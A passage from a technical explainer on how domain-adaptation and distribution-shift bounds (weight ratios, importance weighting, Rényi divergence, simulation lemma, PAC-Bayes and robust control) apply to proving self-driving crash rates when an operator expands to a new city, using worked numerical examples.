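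Han and colleagues calculate how many target labels a prediction-set method needs. Suppose the only answers are "go" and "wait", and the operator wants 95% confidence that the method's list includes the right answer in at least 99% of scenes of each kind. The method then has to include "wait" in every list until the operator has 437 independent labelled scenes from the new city in which waiting was right, and the same applies to "go". If the operator can tolerate only one omission in a million, the number rises to about 4.4 million scenes of each kind.

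## What the bounds say when accidents are rare

Errors of about one in a million matter in a safety claim because crashes are about that rare. Jang's estimate for Waymo in Phoenix, with the mileage corrected as in the first section, is about 4.5 reported crashes of any severity per million miles, so serious crashes must be rarer. Theorem 2's bound is useful only if the distance and λ are also no more than a few parts per million.

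### How small the added terms must be

If each mile is one input and a crash is the error, a total variation distance of 0.1% between two cities adds 1,000 crashes per million miles to the bound, even though a difference that small would be hard to notice in any traffic survey. This setup ignores how single decisions accumulate over a drive. The invented City A and City B differ far more, since 5% of situations are wet in one and 30% in the other. Their total variation distance is therefore at least 25%, which makes the bound for City B at least 250,000 crashes per million miles, compared with an actual rate of 3.70.

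The allowance for sampling error can also be far too large, even in the old city. Hoeffding's inequality allows for chance by adding √(log(1/δ)/2m) to an error rate observed over m records. Counting each mile as one record, 100 million miles without a crash gives an upper limit of 122 crashes per million miles at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). But a car with a true rate above 0.03 per million would have less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a crash, so the evidence supports a limit about 4,000 times lower. *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (2013) develops bounds that scale the allowance to the size of the error, and they tighten faster when the observed error is zero. But the distance and λ in Theorem 2 don't shrink when the car drives better.

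### A hazard that a small distance can hide

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car has one crash per million miles in the old city. It cannot detect steel beams that stick out behind a stopped lorry, and it always hits them. It meets such beams once per 10 million miles in the old city. The new city has a steelworks, and the car meets them there once per 100,000 miles. The cities are otherwise the same.

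Beams cause 0.1 crashes per million miles in the old city and 10 in the new one. Other causes add 0.9 crashes per million miles in both cities, so the total rate is 1 in the old city and 10.9 in the new one, about 11 times as high. The total variation distance between the cities is only about 0.00001.

If the operator knew that distance exactly, adding it to the old rate would give the correct answer, 1 + 9.9 = 10.9. But the operator would have to know the distance to within a few parts per million. At a VC dimension of 1,000, bringing the sampling term in Theorem 2 down to 0.00001 takes about 10<sup>16</sup> independent scenes from each city. An operator could correctly report that the distance was "below 0.1%" even though the new city was about 11 times as dangerous.

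Driving in the new city would reveal the problem much sooner. In 100,000 miles, the car has a 34% chance of not crashing. In 300,000 miles, it would average 3.3 crashes, but a car with the old rate would have a 26% chance of at least one crash over the same distance. With 580,000 miles, an operator who raises the alarm at three crashes would miss the higher rate less than 5% of the time and raise a false alarm about 2% of the time. A human at the wheel could prevent the crashes and count them as interventions. Smaller increases take much longer to detect. Distinguishing a rate of two crashes per million miles from a rate of one, with a 5% chance of missing the increase and a 5% chance of a false alarm, takes roughly 16 million miles.

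### Multiplying the old error rate

Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, a set of lecture slides, gives a bound that multiplies the source error instead of adding to it. Let W be the *weight ratio*, the largest value of p<sub>T</sub>(x)/p<sub>S</sub>(x) over all situations x. (The slides use its inverse.) If the right output for each situation is the same in both cities, then for every rule h:

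ε<sub>T</sub>(h) ≤ W · ε<sub>S</sub>(h)

The target error is the sum, over all situations x, of p<sub>T</sub>(x) times the chance of an error in x. No situation is more than W times as frequent in the new city as in the old one, so the target error is at most W times the source error.

The bound requires that every situation in the new city also occurs in the old one, with the same right answer, but it contains neither λ nor H. In the twelve-gap example of the last section, the cities share no gap lengths, so W is infinite and the bound correctly gives no limit. The bound fails if the same situation has different outcomes in the two cities. City A and City C have the same frequencies, so W is 1 and the bound gives City C a limit of 1.45 crashes per million miles, but its true rate is 3.35.

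Wet situations are six times as frequent in City B as in City A, so W is 6 if nothing else about the situations differs. The limit is then 6 × 1.45 = 8.7 crashes per million miles, while the true rate is 3.70 and the additive limit is 250,000. In the steel-beam example, W is 100 and the limit is 100 crashes per million miles. This is about nine times the true rate, because the bound also multiplies the 0.9 crashes per million miles that do not involve beams.

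Ben-David points out that the bound may become meaningless if no available rule has an error close to zero. When W is 100, a rule that is wrong 2% of the time in the old city has an error bound of 200% in the new one. The bound is therefore better suited to crashes, which are rare, than to errors in individual predictions.

The weight ratio depends on the direction of the move, while the total variation distance is 25% both ways. An operator moving from rainy City B to dry City A has a ratio of only 0.95/0.70, or 1.36, because dry situations are already common in City B. Evidence from a varied city therefore carries over to a less varied one more easily than the other way round.

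### Re-weighting the old city's record

An operator that knows how often each situation occurs in both cities can do better than multiplying the old city's crash rate by the worst ratio. *Importance weighting* counts each crash in the old city p<sub>T</sub>(x)/p<sub>S</sub>(x) times, where x is the situation in which the crash happened, and p<sub>T</sub>(x) and p<sub>S</sub>(x) are the frequencies of that situation in the new and old cities. On average, the resulting crash rate equals the new city's.

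Suppose a car drives 100 million miles in City A and has 95 crashes in dry conditions and 50 in wet ones, as its rates predict. The weights are 0.70/0.95 = 0.737 for dry and 6 for wet. The estimate for City B is therefore 95 × 0.737 + 50 × 6 = 370 crashes per 100 million miles, or 3.70 per million, which is the correct rate. The estimate's standard error is 0.43 per million, the same as the operator would get by driving 20 million miles in City B.

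The steel beams make the estimate much less precise. In 100 million old-city miles, the car hits beams about ten times, and each crash counts 100 times. The estimate averages 10.9 crashes per million miles, with a standard error of 3.2, so the whole log gives only as much precision as about 1.1 million miles of driving in the new city. With a log of one million miles, 90% of operators would have hit no beams and would estimate about 0.9 crashes per million. Most of the others would have hit one and would estimate about 100. The average over all operators is correct, but almost none of them gets an estimate near it.

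*Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) proves that the variance of the weights is d<sub>2</sub> − 1, where d<sub>2</sub> is the average weight over the target's situations. For Cities A and B, d<sub>2</sub> is 2.3. For the steel beams it is only 1.001, because nearly every mile has a weight close to 1. Re-weighting is harder for the beams than this small variance suggests, because the weights are large exactly where the car crashes.

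The simplest bound that Cortes and colleagues give for a single rule depends on d<sub>2</sub> and on the largest weight. If the 100-million-mile log contains exactly ten beam crashes, the bound puts the new city's rate at no more than 258 crashes per million miles, at 95% confidence. A sharper version, which also uses the size of the error, gives about 23. Capping the weights would reduce the variance, but they warn that it may not improve performance. With a cap of 10, the estimate for the new city would be 1.9 crashes per million miles instead of 10.9.

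Re-weighting can also fail when the new city is merely more varied. Cortes and colleagues trained classifiers with source and target data drawn from bell curves of different widths. When the source was 0.3 times as wide as the target, the error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 training points. At 0.75 times the width, the classifiers learned successfully. The weights have a finite variance only if the source is more than about 0.71 times as wide as the target, and below that a few extreme records dominate the result.

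All of this assumes that the operator knows the weights. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (Kouw and Loog, 2019) describes several ways to estimate them. One is to weight each source record by the number of target records that are closer to it than to any other source record. In the steel-beam example, a log of 100,000 miles from the new city has a 37% chance of containing no beams. The beam crashes would then get a weight of zero, and the estimate would fall to 0.9 crashes per million miles, below the old city's rate. A common fix is to add one to every count. But if the new city's log is much shorter than the old city's, this pulls every weight towards 1 and makes the two cities look the same.

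### Between the average ratio and the largest

The largest ratio can be infinite for two distributions that are almost identical. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012), a post on the blog Three-Toed Sloth, gives the example of two bell curves of equal width with centres 0.05 standard deviations apart, whose ratio grows without limit far from the centre. The post calls the assumption of bounded weights "so incredibly restrictive as to be useless", but adds that the huge weights apply only to inputs that are very improbable under both distributions.

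That is reassuring for ordinary errors but less so for crashes, because a well-tested car's remaining failures are likely to occur in situations that are rare in both cities.

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, prove a family of bounds that use different averages of the ratio. For any number α greater than 1, let

d<sub>α</sub> = [ Σ<sub>x</sub> p<sub>T</sub>(x)<sup>α</sup> / p<sub>S</sub>(x)<sup>α−1</sup> ]<sup>1/(α−1)</sup>

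This is a form of the *Rényi divergence*. At α = 2 it is the d<sub>2</sub> of Cortes and colleagues, and as α grows it approaches W. If both cities have the same right answers and no error costs more than 1, then:

ε<sub>T</sub>(h) ≤ (d<sub>α</sub> · ε<sub>S</sub>(h))<sup>(α−1)/α</sup>

The proof writes each term of the target error as a product of two factors, one containing the ratio and the other the error. It then applies Hölder's inequality, which bounds a sum of products using the sizes of the two factors.

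The exponent makes the bound loose when errors are rare. At α = 2 the bound takes a square root, so a source error of one in a million gives a limit of about one in a thousand, even if the cities are identical. Larger values of α reduce this effect but give more weight to extreme ratios. For the steel beams, the best choice is about α = 4, which gives a limit of 58 crashes per million miles, lower than the 100 from the largest ratio.

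Mansour and colleagues also prove that the bound is nearly as tight as possible in general. They construct a target in which every situation where the rule errs is more frequent by the same factor. When d<sub>2</sub> is 1.001, as it is for the beams, this factor can be 31. An operator who knows only that d<sub>2</sub> is 1.001 therefore cannot rule out that crashes will be 31 times as frequent in the target city.

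### Situations the old city rarely or never supplied

The multiplicative bounds are weak for situations that are rare in the old city, and they give no limit if some situation never occurs there. Johansson and colleagues handle these situations separately by setting a threshold for how common a situation must be there. Above the threshold, each error counts in proportion to its weight. Below it, errors keep a weight of 1, and the bound adds the extra probability those situations have in the target.

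The result combines the strengths of both kinds of bound. If the threshold is one in a million miles, wet and dry driving are both above it, so the limit for City B is the re-weighted rate, 3.70. Meeting steel beams is below the threshold, so the limit there is the old rate plus the added probability, 1 + 9.9 = 10.9. Both limits equal the true rates.

| Bound | City A to City B (crashes per million miles) | Steel beams (crashes per million miles) |
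|---|---|---|
| Old rate plus total variation distance | 250,000 | 10.9 |
| Rényi, α = 2 | 1,830 | 1,000 |
| Rényi, α = 4 | 119 | 58 |
| Old rate times largest ratio | 8.7 | 100 |
| Johansson and colleagues, threshold of one in a million | 3.70 | 10.9 |
| True rate | 3.70 | 10.9 |

These figures assume that the operator knows every frequency exactly and that the chance of a crash in each situation is the same in both cities.

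Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, also give the uncovered part of the target its own term. Their bound is for systems in which many rules, called voters, make the decision together. PAC-Bayesian theory studies the average error of a voter drawn at random, with a probability equal to its weight in the vote. If two voters are drawn, then for a yes-or-no decision either they disagree, so exactly one is wrong, or they agree and are both right or both wrong. The average error is therefore half the rate of disagreement plus the rate at which both are wrong. The bound treats these two parts differently:

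average target error ≤ ½ d<sub>T</sub> + β<sub>q</sub> · e<sub>S</sub><sup>1−1/q</sup> + η

Here d<sub>T</sub> is how often two voters disagree in the new city, which the operator can measure without labels. e<sub>S</sub> is how often both are wrong in the old city, and β<sub>q</sub> is an average of the ratio between the cities, which approaches the largest ratio as q grows. The last term, η, is the share of the new city's situations that never occur in the old one, times the worst error rate of any voter in them, so it can't be larger than that share. The error of the combined vote is at most twice the average error of the voters.

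When the two cities are identical, this bound equals the true average error, which is not true in general of the bound in Theorem 2. But this bound still includes a disagreement term, so if the voters disagree on one mile in 10,000, it rises by 50 errors per million miles. Disagreement also doesn't reveal a weakness that all the voters share. For example, if none of them can detect steel beams, they will agree even when the car is about to hit one.

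Germain and colleagues apply their ratio to pairs of a situation and its right answer, so a situation whose right answer has changed counts as uncovered. In the last section's example of turning right on red, the scene paired with "wait" occurs only in the new city, where it makes up 3% of situations, so η is up to 3%. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (2018) gives a Rényi bound over such pairs, and the bound requires every pair in the target to occur in the source.

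The same method works for crashes if each pair consists of a situation and whether the car crashed in it. Dry crashes are three times as frequent in City C as in City A, so the largest ratio is 3 and the limit is 3 × 1.45 = 4.35, above the true rate of 3.35. But the operator can learn that ratio only from crashes in City C.

An operator also cannot tell from a log whether a situation never occurs in the old city or hasn't occurred yet. The operator may be able to avoid situations the log doesn't cover by excluding them from the ODD, but only if the car can recognise them. For example, a car can stay off streets with tram lines because they are on the map, but it can't avoid steel beams it doesn't detect.

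### How many records adaptation needs

Adapting a rule to a new city can be hard even when the weight ratio is small. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, prove that the number of records needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. This is true even when every input is at most twice as frequent in the target as in the source, the right answers are the same in both, and the learner knows a class with a VC dimension of 1 that contains a perfect rule for the target.

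Let |X| be the number of possible inputs. For some such class, no algorithm can guarantee a target error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ if the labelled source records and unlabelled target records together number fewer than

√[(1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X|]

With ε and δ both at 5%, this is √(0.8|X|). With thirty yes-or-no attributes, it comes to about 29,000 records, with sixty almost a billion, and with a hundred about 10<sup>15</sup>. These figures are for a target error of 5%, which would be far too high for crashes.

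According to Johansson and colleagues, the proof uses the *Left/Right problem*, the task of deciding which of two samples comes from the same distribution as a third. If the possible inputs have no useful structure, the samples don't help with this decision until some inputs appear in more than one of them. That starts to happen when the sample size reaches about the square root of the number of possible inputs.

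The theorem doesn't contradict the multiplicative bound, because it concerns an algorithm that has to find a good rule for the target. If a car already has a very low error in the old city and the ratio is known to be at most 2, its error in the new city is at most twice as high, even without new data. Ben-David adds that if the learner knows a class that contains a perfect rule for the source, labelled source data are enough. The hard case is a system with a substantial error in the old city that has to be adapted to the new one.

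A related result matters more for a safety claim: according to Ben-David, his paper with Urner shows that learning the ratio for each individual input may require unrealistically many records from the target city. The operator can instead estimate ratios for broad categories such as wet and dry, but then it has to assume that each category contains the same mix of situations in both cities.

Ben-David and Urner show that, under some structural assumptions, most of the records can be unlabelled ones from the target. The slides also describe a method that gives each new situation the answer of the most similar labelled situation from the old city. This works if similar situations nearly always have the same right answer. With ten measurements per record, however, halving one term of its error guarantee takes 2,048 times as many labelled records.

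### Whether measuring exposure is cheaper than counting crashes

An operator can measure how often each kind of situation occurs in the new city (the city's *exposure*) and combine this with the old city's crash record, or it can drive in the new city and count crashes. Which method is cheaper depends on the hazard and on what others have already measured.

Exposure to rain is relatively easy to measure. Weather services have usually recorded rain for decades, so the operator can estimate City B's share of wet driving without sending a car there. Combined with 100 million miles in City A, this estimate gives the same precision as 20 million miles in City B. The result is also not very sensitive to errors in the exposure. If the true share of wet driving were 35% instead of 30%, the crash rate would be 4.15 per million miles instead of 3.70. Treating all rain as alike would be a worse mistake.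 If City B's rain came in downpours in which the car crashed twice as often as in City A's rain, City B's crash rate would be 6.70.

Road type is similar, because maps show how many miles of each type the service area contains and traffic counts show how busy those roads are. Maps can also supply the frequency of rare hazards that stay in one place, such as level crossings. A car that meets a level crossing once per 100,000 miles would have to drive about 10 million miles to estimate that frequency to within 10%, but a planned route and a map provide the estimate with little effort.

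Nobody keeps such records for most hazards that involve other road users, including lorries with overhanging beams. The operator has to drive to count these hazards, although it can use any car with suitable sensors and a human driver. If it knows what to look for, it has a 95% chance of meeting the beams at least once in 300,000 miles in the new city, compared with 3% at the old city's frequency. Counting crashes took 580,000 miles, so counting encounters still needs about half as much driving.

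Counting encounters with beams saves more miles when the car usually avoids hitting them. If the car hit the beams in only one encounter out of a hundred, they would raise the new city's crash rate by about 10%, and the operator would need more than a billion miles to detect that from crashes alone. Counting encounters would still take 300,000 miles. But the operator would also need to know the one-in-a-hundred figure, and 100 million miles in the old city would include only about ten encounters with beams, so the operator would have to get the figure from track tests or simulation.

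Hazards that nobody has thought of are harder still. The operator could use the old city's log to list every kind of situation the car has met often enough there, then count the miles in the new city that contain anything else. If it drives m miles in the new city and finds nothing outside the list, it can be 95% confident that such situations occur in at most 3/m of miles. Getting this share below one in a million would take three million miles. But if the system drove three million miles without a crash, the operator could be equally confident that its crash rate is below one per million miles. The theory therefore doesn't reduce the driving needed for situations the old city did not cover, although a human can do that driving before the system is ready to drive there.

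## From single predictions to driving in traffic

The bounds so far treat driving as a series of separate predictions, none of which affects the next, but in traffic the car's response to one situation can change the next one. If the car waits at a junction for a long gap, a queue forms behind it, and a driver in the queue may pull out to overtake. If it brakes hard, the car behind ends up closer.

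The situations a car meets therefore depend on how it drives as well as on the city. A human test driver who doesn't hesitate at that junction doesn't cause the queue, so a log of human driving leaves out situations that the automated car would create.

### How small differences add up over a mile

Let a *state* s be everything about a scene that affects what happens next, such as the positions and speeds of all the vehicles. Let P<sub>S</sub>(·|s) be the distribution of the next state in the old city when the car follows its rule in s, and P<sub>T</sub>(·|s) the same for the new city. Suppose that the total variation distance between these two distributions is at most ε for every s, and that drives start in the same distribution of states in both cities. Then the probabilities of a crash within k steps satisfy:

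|Pr<sub>T</sub>[crash] − Pr<sub>S</sub>[crash]| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>k</sup> ≤ kε

The proof pairs a drive in one city with a drive in the other:

1. Both drives can begin in the same state, because the starting states have the same distribution.
2. If the total variation distance between two distributions is ε, it is possible to draw one value from each so that the values are equal with probability 1 − ε. As long as the two drives are in the same state, their next states can therefore be the same with probability at least 1 − ε.
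3. After k steps, the drives have been identical throughout with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>k</sup>, which is at least 1 − kε.
4. Identical drives both contain a crash or both don't, so the crash probabilities differ by at most the chance that the drives have separated.

A car that makes ten decisions a second at 30 miles an hour takes 1,200 steps per mile. If ε is 0.001, kε is 1.2, so the bound is vacuous. The sharper form, 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>k</sup>, still allows a 70% chance of a crash in every mile. The difference stays below one crash per million miles only if ε is below about 8 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. Measuring to that precision how often one common event follows a single state would take about 10<sup>18</sup> observations of that state.

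### The simulation lemma

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act from rewards, has a similar result called the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. It compares a real environment with an imperfect model of it, and limits how much the value of a *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) can differ between the two. The value is the expected sum of rewards, where each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are the same in both, the usual form of the lemma is:

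|V<sub>real</sub> − V<sub>model</sub>| ≤ γε / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.999 and ε = 0.001, the limit on the difference in value is 999, almost as large as the maximum value of 1,000. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain that the usual proof adds ε to the difference between the two distributions at every step, even after the total passes 100%. They instead track the overlap between the distributions, which is at least (1 − ε)<sup>t</sup> after t steps. This lowers the limit to about 500.

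They also prove that nobody can improve this limit without knowing more about the two environments. Their two-state example carries over easily to driving. Suppose the car never crashes in the old city and crashes with probability ε at every step in the new one. The next-state distributions differ by exactly ε, and the chance of a crash within k steps is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>k</sup>.

An operator who knows where two cities differ, and how often the car is in those places, can get a lower limit. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives the lemma with the average distance over the states that the policy visits, instead of the largest distance in any state. If two cities differ by 0.001 at junctions and not at all elsewhere, and the car spends 2% of its steps at junctions, the average is 0.00002. The limit is then 24,000 extra crashes per million miles, which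 is still far too high.

What happens after the cities diverge matters more. The proof in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) multiplies the difference at each step by the value of the states that follow, which for crashes is the chance that the car will go on to crash. Suppose the junctions in the example differ only in how often they lead to states where that chance is at most one in a thousand. The limit then falls from 24,000 to 24. But the formula combines the states that the car visits in one city with the chance of a crash from those states in the other, so the operator needs data from the new city whichever city supplies each part.

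The weight ratio W from the last section also limits how much more likely a crash can be in the new city, if it is applied to next states. No sequence of k steps is then more than W<sup>k</sup> times as likely in the new city as in the old one, and the same limit applies to a crash within k steps. With W = 1.001, the crash rate per mile is at most 3.3 times as high in the new city. But the ratio must hold for every next state, however rare, and the limit grows quickly with W. In the earlier example of a car ahead that brakes slightly more often in one city, the ratio is 1.1 per second, which compounds to about 93,000 over the 120 seconds it takes to drive a mile.

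*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) applies the same kind of bound to automated driving. It trains a driving policy against simulated traffic designed to make it fail, and bounds the policy's expected cost on real roads. The bound is the cost in training plus a margin that grows with 1/(1 − γ)² and with the square root of a *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. The KL divergence of Q from P is the average of log(Q/P) over outcomes drawn from Q. It is zero if the distributions are identical and infinite if Q can produce an outcome that P cannot.

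If γ were 0.999, the KL divergence would have to be at most about 5 × 10<sup>−25</sup> to keep the margin below a millionth of the largest possible single-step cost. The divergence is between the adversarial traffic and a reference model of traffic, so the certificate also depends on how well that model matches real roads.

### Taking the whole trip as the unit

The other approach is to treat a whole trip as one input. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) does this for robots. It defines an *environment* as everything outside the robot, such as a field of obstacles or gusts of wind, and assumes that each environment is drawn independently from an unknown distribution. Running the policy in an environment gives a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. With the environment as the input and the cost as the error, bounds from ordinary learning theory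 apply. They need no extra term for errors that compound from step to step, because the cost already covers the whole run.

Their bound is for a policy drawn at random from a distribution P each time the robot runs. The designer chooses a "prior" distribution P<sub>0</sub> before seeing any data and then trains P on N environments. With probability at least 1 − δ:

expected cost ≤ training cost + √[ (KL(P‖P<sub>0</sub>) + log(2√N/δ)) / 2N ]

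The KL term raises the limit on the crash rate to account for fitting the policy to the data. It is zero for finished software chosen before the trips took place. After a million independent trips without a crash, the formula gives a 95% confidence limit of about 2,300 crashes per million trips. The sharper version that Majumdar and colleagues use for their reported results gives about 11, and direct counting gives 3.

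To apply this to traffic, the environment has to include how other drivers would respond to anything the car might do. The car's actions then change what happens on a trip but not which environment it is in. But a log records only how people responded to what the car did, so the operator can't observe whole environments, let alone compare their distributions in two cities. The environments may also change if local drivers learn, for example, that the cars always give way.

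### Guarantees for every environment within a stated distance

The PAC-Bayes bound assumes that the robot will meet environments from the same distribution as in training. Majumdar and colleagues relax this assumption by bounding the cost under every distribution within a chosen distance, or *radius*, of the training distribution. They measure distance with *f-divergences*, such as the KL divergence, which average a function of the ratio between two distributions.

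They tested the KL version in simulation on a wheeled robot that steers between cylindrical obstacles using a depth sensor. The obstacles had an average radius of 0.49 metres in training and 0.60 metres in the test, which gave a KL divergence of 0.0819. The table shows the limits on the collision rate with the larger obstacles, at 99% confidence, and the actual rate, estimated from 100,000 environments.

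| Training environments | Limit from training on small obstacles | Limit from training on large obstacles | Actual rate after training on small obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 27.6% | 17.0% | 8.1% |
| 1,000 | 23.8% | 13.8% | 8.0% |
| 5,000 | 19.7% | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| 10,000 | 18.5% | 9.6% | 8.0% |

The robust limit held and was not vacuous. But 500 environments from the new distribution gave a better limit than 10,000 from the old one. More data from the old distribution can't close this gap, because the allowance for the radius doesn't shrink as the data grow.

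In a separate test without a change of distribution, Majumdar and colleagues trained a small drone in 1,000 simulated environments. The bound guaranteed a success rate of 88.6%, and the real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights.

For rare crashes, the radius has to be far smaller. A radius of 0.0819 around a city with one crash per million trips allows a crash in about 1% of trips. To guarantee that the rate no more than doubles, the radius has to be below 4 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. In the steel beam example from the last section, the divergence is about 0.00004 per mile. An operator who knew that divergence would calculate an upper limit of 18 crashes per million miles, while the true rate is 10.9. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) gives a simpler bound, in which the expected cost rises by at most √(ρ/2) within a KL radius ρ. Limiting the rise to one in a million with that bound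 requires a radius of 2 × 10<sup>−12</sup>.

Another option is the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance between partners in an optimal-transport pairing like Chen and Xia's. Unlike the KL divergence, it stays finite when the new city has situations that never occur in the old one. In *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, Herceg and Antunes (2026) prove that moving to any distribution within a Wasserstein radius ρ adds at most L·ρ to the expected cost, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the cost as a function of the disturbances. L depends on the controller, so a controller that reacts less sharply to disturbances has a lower limit on the added cost.

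The method was worked out for linear systems and tested on a simulated point mass over ten time steps, with a radius of 0.08. When the disturbances shifted, the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound failed at every sample size, while the robust bound held. The shift was chosen to lie inside the radius, so the test couldn't show what happens outside it. A crash recorded as 0 or 1 also has no finite Lipschitz constant, so an operator would have to use a smoother measure, such as the distance to the nearest road user.

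In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study a vehicle that plans its path among others whose behaviour may change with traffic density, visibility or social norms. They use *conformal prediction*, which puts a margin around each predicted path, wide enough to have contained the real paths in a chosen share of past runs. The guarantee that the margin will contain new paths equally often no longer holds if the environment changes, so they widen the margin to cover every distribution within a distance r of the original. If r is measured as total variation distance, the margin has to contain the real paths in an extra share r of past runs. A planner whose margin may fail in only one run in a million therefore can't allow for an r above one in a million.

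They keep r small by measuring something observable, such as traffic density, and generating synthetic data to match it. The radius then only has to cover the gap between the generated data and reality. This reduced safety violations in a simulator, but it assumes that the observable quantity captures most of the difference between environments.

Other recent work applies a radius at different points in the system. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Wasserstein sets around each next-state distribution, which is the step-by-step approach. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) describes a filter that takes over from a robot's ordinary planner only when a safety violation is imminent. The filter certifies safety using samples from the original distribution, and allows for a shift by applying a stricter test to simulated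 runs.

### Who chooses the radius

All of these guarantees hold only if the new environment lies within the radius, and the theorems don't establish whether it does. Majumdar and colleagues could calculate the radius because they had designed both distributions of obstacles, but an operator entering a new city has no formula for calculating it.

The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) explains that standard methods for choosing a radius from data usually shrink it as the number of data points grows, so that it covers the likely gap between a sample and the distribution it came from. With data from a billion miles in Phoenix, such a method would give a very small radius around Phoenix, but this would not show whether Atlanta was inside it.

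*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) enlarges the radius until the resulting guarantee holds often enough on recorded outcomes. For a new city, those outcomes would have to come from driving there.

The operator could also try to use unlabelled logs to measure the distance. As shown earlier, logs can't give a useful upper limit on the total variation distance for continuous data. The Wasserstein distance is easier to estimate, but the error shrinks only as about n<sup>−1/d</sup> for n trips with d measurements each. With ten measurements per trip, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many trips.

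Past expansions are another source of evidence. An operator that runs in Phoenix and 14 other cities could use the largest distance between Phoenix and any of the others as the radius, if it could measure those distances. If the next city were a random draw from the same pool, it would have a one in 15 chance of falling outside that radius, which is high for a safety claim. Operators also don't choose cities at random, and if they start with the easier ones, the chance is higher.

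Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues replace the radius with an assessor's degree of belief that the new area is no worse than the old one. In their example, that belief is 90%, and the assessor is 80% sure that the failure rate in each area is at most one in 10,000 scenarios. Given these beliefs, they calculate the lowest possible confidence that the failure rate in the new area is at most one in 1,000. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new area, this confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more in the new area would.

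Further evidence from the old area adds less and less, because the limit depends on the assessor's beliefs. The 90% is based on adverse scenarios being less common in the new area, which supports the belief but doesn't determine the number.

### New software releases

The bounds for a single rule also assume that the rule stays the same, but operators update their software. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) points out that a redesign after a fatal crash could make the earlier fatality data obsolete. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) limits its results to the periods between significant software updates or changes of operating environment. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the software fixed and leave updates to future work.

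The argument with paired drives also limits how much a software change can affect the crash rate. Suppose the operator replays the old release's logs through the new release, and the two choose different actions in one mile out of ten. Until the first difference, a drive would have been the same with either release. The crash rates in that city can therefore differ by at most one crash per ten miles, or 100,000 per million miles. Calculating this limit takes no labels, but it is useful only if the releases almost never differ, and an update that improves the driving has to differ somewhere. If the operator also moves to a new city, the limit for the software change is added to the limit for the move.

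*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) takes a similar approach for controllers that change between rounds of operation. A safety threshold calibrated under one policy isn't directly valid for the next, because the new policy changes the distribution of trajectories. The method adds an allowance, which assumes that the safety scores of two policies starting from the same point differ by at most a known amount. That amount would be hard to establish for driving software built on neural networks.

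PAC-Bayes control handles training better because its bound holds for whatever policy the training produces. But the bound requires the cost of that policy in every training environment, and an operator can't repeat last year's drives with this year's software. The operator can only simulate them, and the simulator has to predict how other drivers would have responded to actions the old software never took. The simulation lemma then applies to the difference between the simulator and the real city.

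## What experiments show about distance and loss of performance

Even when a bound is too large to use, the distance in it can still predict loss of accuracy well. If systems reliably lose more accuracy in domains further from the old one, an operator could rank new cities by distance, or use past moves to estimate the loss at a given distance. Researchers can test this by measuring the distance between two domains, moving a system from one to the other, and using labels from the new domain to measure the lost accuracy.

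Most of these experiments date from before 2025 and use language or image classifiers. Two studies from 2026 are closer to an operator's problem, but one used simulation and the other used data from only four cities.

### Product reviews

Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon reviews of clothing, books, DVDs, kitchenware and electronics. Classifiers predicted from the text whether a review was positive (four or five stars) or negative (one or two). Each type of product counts as a domain, because reviewers use different words for books than for kitchenware. The classifiers gave a weight to each of 1,600 common words and two-word phrases and compared the total for each review with a threshold.

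In an experiment on product reviews, the distance between two types of product was measured by training a separate classifier to tell their reviews apart. Two types count as similar here if the same words occur about equally often in their reviews. Classifiers trained on products further from clothing made more errors on clothing reviews, as the theory suggests. But clothing was the only target and there were only four sources, so this is weak evidence of a general pattern.

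The bound itself gave no useful number. Ben-David and colleagues left out the sampling term in Theorem 2, which is roughly 900% for the 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews they had of each type. They also left out λ, which they judged negligible because words of praise mean much the same in any review. They added that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ would not need to adapt a classifier. The bound also requires an upper limit on the true distance, but their measured distance was only a lower limit. All three choices make the result smaller, yet for books and DVDs the distance alone was still well above 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

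The theory was better at predicting how to mix old (source) and new (target) data in training. With 1,600 features and a distance of 0.715, it implies that once there are more than about 3,130 labelled target examples, training should use only those, because adding even unlimited source data would make the classifier worse. In the experiments, the mixture the theory predicted would be best also gave a low error rate.

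### How much of the loss a distance explains

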